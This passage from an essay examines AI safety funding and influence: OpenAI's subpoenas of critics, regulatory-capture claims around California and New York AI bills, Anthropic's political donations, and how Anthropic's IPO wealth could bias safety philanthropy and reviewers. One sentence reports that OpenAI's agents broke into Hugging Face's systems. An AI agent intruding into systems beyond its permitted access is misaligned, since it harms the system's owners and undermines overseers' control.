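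OpenAI said it wanted to know who was paying its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary complained that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had taken Musk's side over the restructuring, and said using a sheriff was standard procedure.

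The subpoena recipients denied that Musk funded them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had simply asked, he would have answered "man I wish" (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Calvin said OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this".

OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for all of its funding sources and its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups. A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying the people who file briefs against it, but these requests went much further. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, which is hostile to OpenAI but links to its full defence, says that the judge reprimanded the company for how far its requests went beyond the case. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment,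 publicly criticised the subpoenas. None of the recipients' accounts mentions OpenAI finding the money it was looking for.

Sacks thought Anthropic was behind the push for state laws, while OpenAI suspected Musk, or perhaps Meta. Musk, Meta and Anthropic compete with each other and have wanted quite different things from government, yet critics of AI safety groups often treat these suspicions as a single accusation. A simpler explanation would be that the groups believed in their own bills.

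### How capture would work

The argument holds only if a rule costs Anthropic's rivals more than it costs Anthropic, and the company has some way to influence the people who write or enforce that rule. These conditions are a better test of the argument than anyone's sincerity.

The most familiar way a law can favour large companies is by imposing a fixed cost. Suppose that complying takes $3 million a year for a company of any size. That is 6 per cent of revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, but only 0.03 per cent for a company earning $10 billion. The large company might welcome the law if it drove a few start-ups out of business. Lawmakers can prevent most of this by exempting small companies. SB 53's main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, so the smallest company they cover would pay about 0.6 per cent of its revenue in this example.

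Other routes affect large rivals too:

| Rule | Who might suffer more than Anthropic | Who would write the details or enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy and report incidents | Companies that do neither | State officials |
| Get permission before releasing a model | Newcomers, who can less easily afford to wait | A federal agency short of technical staff |
| Pay for harm that others do with a model | Companies that let anyone download their models | Courts |
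| Admit outside evaluators | Companies that evaluators have never worked with | Evaluators such as METR, or whoever appoints them |
| Restrict chip exports | Chinese developers, and American chipmakers | The Commerce Department |

Horizon and RAND matter because of the last column. An agency that has to judge AI models will need people who understand them, and many of those people have worked at AI companies or taken money from the same few donors. Horizon has already placed a fellow in the Commerce Department's export control office to research those controls, which Anthropic favours.

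Export controls are the best case for the capture argument. Safety groups and Anthropic both support them, and they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American companies. But Anthropic depends on suppliers that oppose the controls, and Amodei wrote in a reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, that the company's position had caused problems with those suppliers. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries. It loses customers by doing so, which would be an odd choice for a company that cared only about its market share. National security officials also wanted the controls, for their own reasons.

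The first row is harder to interpret. A rule that makes everyone copy Anthropic's practices is what Amodei's strategy of raising the industry's standards calls for, but it would also raise rivals' costs more than Anthropic's. So Anthropic's support for such a rule doesn't show whether the company is acting from public spirit or self-interest. Bills that would have gone against Anthropic's interests are more useful evidence, along with what the safety groups did when the company objected.

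### Where the groups and Anthropic agreed and differed

The sponsors of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, wanted a stricter law than Anthropic did, and most of the industry opposed the bill outright. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. One sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had received Open Philanthropy grants. Anthropic lobbied to weaken the bill, as Mikhail Samin has described, and opposed enforcement before any harm had happened. California's governor vetoed the bill.

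This is the clearest evidence against the idea that funded groups take their policies from Anthropic. It also counts against the idea that Anthropic wanted the toughest possible rules to crush its rivals. If that had been the plan, Anthropic would have fought to keep the state's powers to act early, since it was better prepared for them than most companies.

Anthropic and the safety groups agreed on SB 53 the following year. The law is milder, requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, much of which Anthropic already did. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role, argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, and took a political risk in doing so. Sacks's attack, two weeks after the governor signed the law, suggests the risk was real. The claim about a stronger version is harder to check without the company's drafts and letters.

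Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments about making it consistent with other standards. Mowshowitz considers this false, citing a letter that OpenAI sent the governor. Whatever its view then, by August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to add rules to the same law, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If Anthropic had designed SB 53 to hurt OpenAI, it would be surprising for OpenAI to ask for a stronger version. Both companies may now be large enough to gain from rules that burden newcomers, though SB 53's exemption for smaller companies makes that explanation less plausible.

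New York's RAISE Act divided them again. Encode supported it, but Clark said in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it did not apply to small companies. New York's governor signed a version closer to SB 53 that December. Anthropic would have been unlikely to complain on behalf of start-ups if it had wanted to burden them. Large companies do sometimes cite harm to small ones when they dislike a bill for their own reasons, but if Anthropic was doing that, it was trying to avoid regulation, which is the opposite of what Sacks accused it of.

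In 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It was a variation on an earlier proposal, the Frontier Act, and Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than that proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was perhaps no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin, whose work on SB 53 had supposedly served Anthropic, attacked the draft in public. He thought its wording would stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems and make it extremely hard for the federal government to do so.

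The second complaint is awkward for Amodei because he had published an essay in June asking for the government to have the power to stop a model's release, and that power is worth little if officials can almost never use it. Amodei thanked Calvin for the scrutiny and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but he did not accept Calvin's broader criticism of the company.

Replacing many state laws with one federal law would be convenient for every large AI company, including Anthropic's rivals. The push for this looks like ordinary corporate lobbying for lighter and more predictable rules. Critics should watch for that kind of self-interest, but the safety groups were not serving it, and one of their best-known advocates led the objections.

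Despite these bills, the companies could still influence safety groups in subtler ways. Groups might avoid proposing a rule because they know every company, even the friendliest, would fight it. The critics in 2023 had something like this in mind when they worried about immediate harms. But they predicted that safety groups would distract lawmakers from rules that restricted the companies, and within a year those groups were sponsoring a bill that most of the companies were trying to defeat.

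### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

Anthropic has also paid for advocacy directly. In early 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards and is allied with three super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Journalists assumed the money would help elect candidates who supported regulation. The super PACs' main opponent was Leading the Future, which claimed to have raised $125 million from donors including the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

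Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using its gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected months of news stories that got this wrong. Transformer pointed out that the mistake had probably helped Public First Action, since it made the group look like a match for Leading the Future and might have reassured politicians who wanted to support regulation.

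The restriction matters less than it seems. Tax rules do not let a non-profit of this type make election work its main activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on such work. If the group spends Anthropic's $20 million on public education, it can spend almost $20 million from other donors on election work without breaking that limit. Without Anthropic's gift, those donors would have had to fund the education too. The gift can also pay for advertisements that praise a politician without asking for votes. One such advertisement in New Jersey said the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer".

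Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* raised the more serious problem of undisclosed donors. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs and would not say who had given the money, none of which could have come from Anthropic's gift. Super PACs must name their donors, but non-profits like Public First Action don't have to, so routing money through one keeps the original donors secret. Leading the Future named all of its super PAC's donors, although it also funds a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

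Six people had given openly to the Public First Action super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and another Anthropic researcher. The largest named donor, the academic Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 to counter the industry's political spending and told Transformer that the secrecy "seems pretty standard". Such secrecy is standard in Washington, but it is a poor choice for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its first policy issue. It also leaves the group unable to refute the charge that Anthropic's wealth funds it, because some of the unnamed donors could be Anthropic employees or investors.

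Both stories came from an outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, yet they embarrassed Anthropic and its political allies a few months before an election in which AI regulation was at stake.

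## Anthropic employees' wealth as a source of safety funding

The gifts that Anthropic researchers made to super PACs are tiny compared with what the company's founders and staff have promised to charity. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and about half of the staff take part in a scheme under which Anthropic adds to their donations. At the current share price, even a tenth of what the founders pledged would be about twice as much as Coefficient Giving has directed in its history. Some of that money will probably go to groups that study, advise or criticise Anthropic.

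### From private shares to a public listing

Until 2026 the wealth existed mostly on paper, because shares in a private company are hard to sell. In February 2026, less than two weeks after a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find sellers, and that many staff seemed to think the company was worth more. Their view gained support from revenue, which rose 1,300 per cent to $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

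Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share and raised $93.5 billion, the most of any public offering on record (*Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026)). The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell as low as $73.85 within a week, and closed at $126 on 4 December. That price values the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report.

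Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for some $280 million, only 1.4 per cent of their holding. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring (KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), although some restricted shares should become available on 15 December (MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*). Charities have therefore received very little of this wealth so far.

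### How much the pledges are worth

At the February valuation, and on Forbes's estimate of about 1.8 per cent of the company for each founder, the seven pledges together came to

7 × 0.018 × $380 billion × 0.8 = $38 billion.

The prospectus allows a better calculation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding after the sale, including a small number of options and stock units, and the seven add up to 1.673 billion shares. At $126 a share, the pledges are worth

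1.673 billion × $126 × 0.8 = $169 billion,

or about $24 billion per founder. The Forbes estimate has held up well, since each founder still owns about 1.8 per cent of the shares that Anthropic has issued. The figure drops to 1.3 per cent if the count includes shares that the company may yet issue to staff and others. The same choice explains why The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives two values for the company at the same closing price, $1.27 trillion and $1.75 trillion. It makes no difference to the pledges, which depend only on how many shares the founders own and what each one sells for.

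According to KSL, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. Transformer wrote in early 2026 that the founders' pledges were nearly ten times Coefficient's total. That implies a total of about $4 billion, so Transformer must have used an older or narrower figure. The pledges are now worth about 21 times KSL's $8 billion figure. They gained $70 billion in the nine days after the November low, when they were worth $99 billion.

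Employees, as well as the founders, are a source of funding. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that Anthropic's contribution could add $53 billion. Anthropic matches pledges from longer-serving staff three for one and those from newer staff one for one. It has also promised 5 per cent of its shares to its own Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. TechCrunch assumed a share price of about $95, so its figures need adjusting too.

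| Source | Shares | Value at $126 | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.34 billion | $169B | Voluntary, and they can withdraw |
| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | about $30B | Legally binding for at least some |
| Anthropic's match | over 550 million | over $69B | Depends on employees giving first |
| Public Benefit Fund | nearly 850 million | $107B | Anthropic owns the fund |

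The total is about $375 billion, though the first two rows may overlap if founders have put some of their shares into the staff scheme.

The founders' pledges are the largest but also the weakest in law. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes that the founders can withdraw them, and Holden Karnofsky said in 2023 that his wife's pledge was not legally binding. The staff scheme is firmer, and at least one employee has described making a legally binding pledge of half their shares. Anthropic told investors that it had set aside shares to match pledges made before 30 September. More than 60 current and former employees have also pledged at least 10 per cent of their income through Giving What We Can, but that is a public commitment, not a contract.

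Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. They cannot take back what they give, but they can recommend which grants it pays for. Such funds already hold 4.6 million Anthropic shares that Dario Amodei has the right to vote. If all of those shares came from him, he has given away about 2 per cent of his stake.

### How a bias could arise without anyone intending it

Much of this money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, but the amounts are so large that a small part could transform AI safety. If the seven founders gave away a tenth of their pledges each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $1.7 billion a year. Manifund expects all funders together to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

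Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this would make independent scrutiny of AI companies depend on how highly investors value them. A crash in AI shares might not matter much if it meant that AI was advancing slowly, which was part of Jaan Tallinn's reason for holding such shares. But if a serious accident caused the crash, safety groups would lose income just when governments needed their help.

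The more common worry is about which groups get the money. People who think the only safe course is to stop building frontier AI rarely take jobs at Anthropic. Its employees spend years among colleagues who think a careful company can make things better, and they will often ask advisers from the same circles where to give. Even if each of them honestly chooses the projects that look best, their combined giving will still lean towards work that makes Anthropic's models safer without slowing the company down.

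Suppose one group helps companies test their models, another campaigns to stop them, and each has a budget of $10 million. New donors then give $50 million, 90 per cent of it to the first group. The campaigners' budget rises to $15 million, but their share of the combined budget falls from 50 per cent to 21 per cent. Nobody has punished them, and they may even be grateful for the extra money. But the first group can now hire more people, train more newcomers and send more experts to meet officials.

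Transformer quotes a forum user's prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, these donors are unlikely to give much to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or to PauseAI, which already blames Anthropic's influence for its lack of support from Coefficient. Moskovitz's gift to the institute shows that an early Anthropic investor can fund people who want the company to stop, but he made most of his money elsewhere and doesn't work at Anthropic.

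In a post that Transformer also quotes, Karnofsky favoured ways of getting companies to reduce risk without having to slow down. Critics consider this motivated reasoning, but it may also be good advice, since companies are much more likely to adopt safeguards that require little sacrifice. A donor can therefore prefer such work for sound reasons and also profit from that preference, which makes the bias hard to detect.

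### The rule about reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become "a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profits that might do the reviewing.

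A non-profit that depended on such donations might technically comply with the rule by owning no Anthropic shares. But its budget would still rise and fall with the share price, and it would rely on people whose work it was judging for its next gift. Anthropic's donation match makes the problem worse. If a long-serving employee gives such a non-profit $1 million in shares, the company adds $3 million and so provides three-quarters of the money.

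In October Anthropic said that its evaluators should not depend on it financially. A reviewer that received many employee donations matched by Anthropic would plainly fail that test, but it might pass if the donations were unmatched. METR avoids this uncertainty by refusing donations from employees of frontier companies. Anthropic could resolve it for other reviewers by counting gifts from its staff as a financial interest and refusing to match donations to any group that reviews it.

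### Reasons to worry less

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, who disagree with each other, and some have given money to campaigns for stricter regulation. If only 2 per cent of the employees' pledges and the company's match went to groups that oppose frontier AI altogether, those groups would get about $2 billion, more than the whole field expects this year. But people who conclude that Anthropic should shut down tend to leave the company, and those who leave early have fewer shares to give.

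After FTX collapsed in 2022, some of the charities it had funded had to return their grants. Jeff Kaufman, who has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that this would not happen to donations of honestly earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry failed. A group with several years of spending in the bank can therefore risk offending its donors, but one that needs a new grant every year cannot, so the length of the grants matters as well as their source.

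Caution may not always cost Anthropic's shareholders money. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that investors took the delay as a sign of strength. But other good news came out that day, including the company's entry into several major share indexes, and a six-week delay is far from the kind of halt campaigners want. Still, an employee who supports modest restraint may have less to lose than critics assume.

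Other funders are adding money too. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, began a $500 million programme on AI (Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025)). Spread over five years, that is $100 million a year, about 5 per cent of what Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026, and it also covers education, the humanities and labour. Governments pay for some evaluation, for example through British and European contributions to METR. These sources make it easier for some groups to do without Anthropic money, but they would have to grow many times over to match it across the field.

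One critic has proposed a test of whether the worry is justified. If it is, then within five years money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI should have grown more slowly than the rest. The funding share would be easy to interpret, but slower growth would need more care, because donors get no tax deduction for gifts to many lobbying groups, which could hold back those groups' growth whatever Anthropic's staff thought of them.

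### Funds controlled by the companies

Employees at least make their decisions separately, whereas the Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns (The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*). The plan still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*). Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying how AI affects workers, and thinks it may need to do something bolder.

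The fund may receive another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent, if the board agrees. According to UA.News, the next threshold is about $124.50 a share, and the closing price on 4 December was above that. The fund's detailed terms determine whether one day above the threshold is enough. The extra shares would be worth about $43 billion, so every charity that hoped for a grant would have a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise.

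The fund cannot pay for lobbying or political contributions, which rules out the most obvious way of buying influence but also prevents it from supporting a campaign for stricter laws. It can still pay for research that lawmakers read. Anthropic is the fund's only owner, so an economist who used its money to show that Anthropic's products were destroying jobs would be criticising the company behind the grant. The fund is also unsuitable for anyone reviewing Anthropic's models, since a grant from it would be a payment from the company.

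The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict but more power. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion this spring, and it appoints OpenAI's directors. If the foundation thought a product was dangerous, it could try to stop the release instead of paying outside critics to object. But a decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $22 billion, nearly 90 times the $250 million that Manifund expects it to give to AI safety this year. There is no public list of the foundation's safety grants, so outsiders can't tell whether any went to OpenAI's critics.

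### Comparing the safeguards

People who want to accept this money without its bias have several options, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make the pledges legally binding | Donors backing out, or threatening to | Donors could not adapt to a change in their circumstances |
| Sell the shares early | Grants affecting the value of the donor's own fund | Any later rise in the share price |
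| Pool gifts so that donors and grantees cannot identify each other | Rewards and punishments for particular groups | Donors' control, and perhaps some of their generosity |
| Let independent grantmakers choose | Donors and their colleagues deciding which critics deserve money | Time to find and train suitable people |
| Refuse gifts from company staff | The recipient depending on people it has to judge | Income, especially for new groups |

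Binding pledges would do the most to secure the money, but they would do almost nothing to reduce the bias. A founder legally obliged to give away 80 per cent of a stake still has strong reasons to want the stake to grow, and can still choose who gets the money.

Selling shares early deals with that problem directly. When asked about his wife's shares, Karnofsky mentioned their voting rights, but those are now a much weaker reason to keep the shares. A single special share gives the seven founders jointly 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*), so they can part with their ordinary shares and keep control.

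The sales need not flood the market either. Investors have been trading about 244 million Anthropic shares a day on average. At 5 per cent of that volume, the founders could sell all the shares they have pledged in about 110 trading days, or five months, though trading will probably slow as the excitement of the listing fades. The main risk is selling too soon. A donor who sold at the offer price would have missed a 52 per cent gain by 4 December, though selling at the end of the first day would have avoided a 24 per cent fall over the following week.

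The best version would combine the two by having donors irrevocably give their shares to a charitable fund that had to sell them on a fixed schedule. American charities generally pay no tax on the gain when they sell donated shares, so more money would be left for charity than if the donors sold first. By contrast, a donor-advised fund set up by Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, according to Financial Express.

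Selling their Anthropic shares would not change whom the donors work with or what they believe about safety, so somebody else should choose at least some of the grants. That would take time to arrange, because by one estimate only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants, and many of them have friends at Anthropic. A blind pool, which hides the source of the money from the groups it funds, would need the same people to run it. A group that received a sudden large grant in 2027 could also easily guess where the money came from. Some groups would object to not knowing who funded them, after what happened to those that took money from FTX.

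Donors could avoid much of the difficulty by swapping causes. An Anthropic employee who wanted to support both malaria prevention and AI oversight could give everything to malaria, while a donor with the same two interests but no AI shares gave everything to oversight. Both causes would get as much as before, and the overseers would not depend on Anthropic. Coefficient's default of giving AI shares to a malaria charity works similarly. But few people outside the industry have fortunes of this size and want to spend them on AI oversight, so it is hard to find enough donors to swap with.

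Refusing the money makes most sense for groups that evaluate Anthropic or help write the rules it must follow. METR's recent fundraising suggests that the best-known evaluators can raise enough without it. A new group with no reputation would find that much harder, though it could apply to the Astralis Foundation, which also refuses such money. Groups that refuse direct gifts also need to ask where their other funders get their money. Coefficient and Longview both invite wealthy donors to give through their funds, so an Anthropic employee's donation could reach an evaluator without its knowledge unless the funders kept such donations in a separate account.
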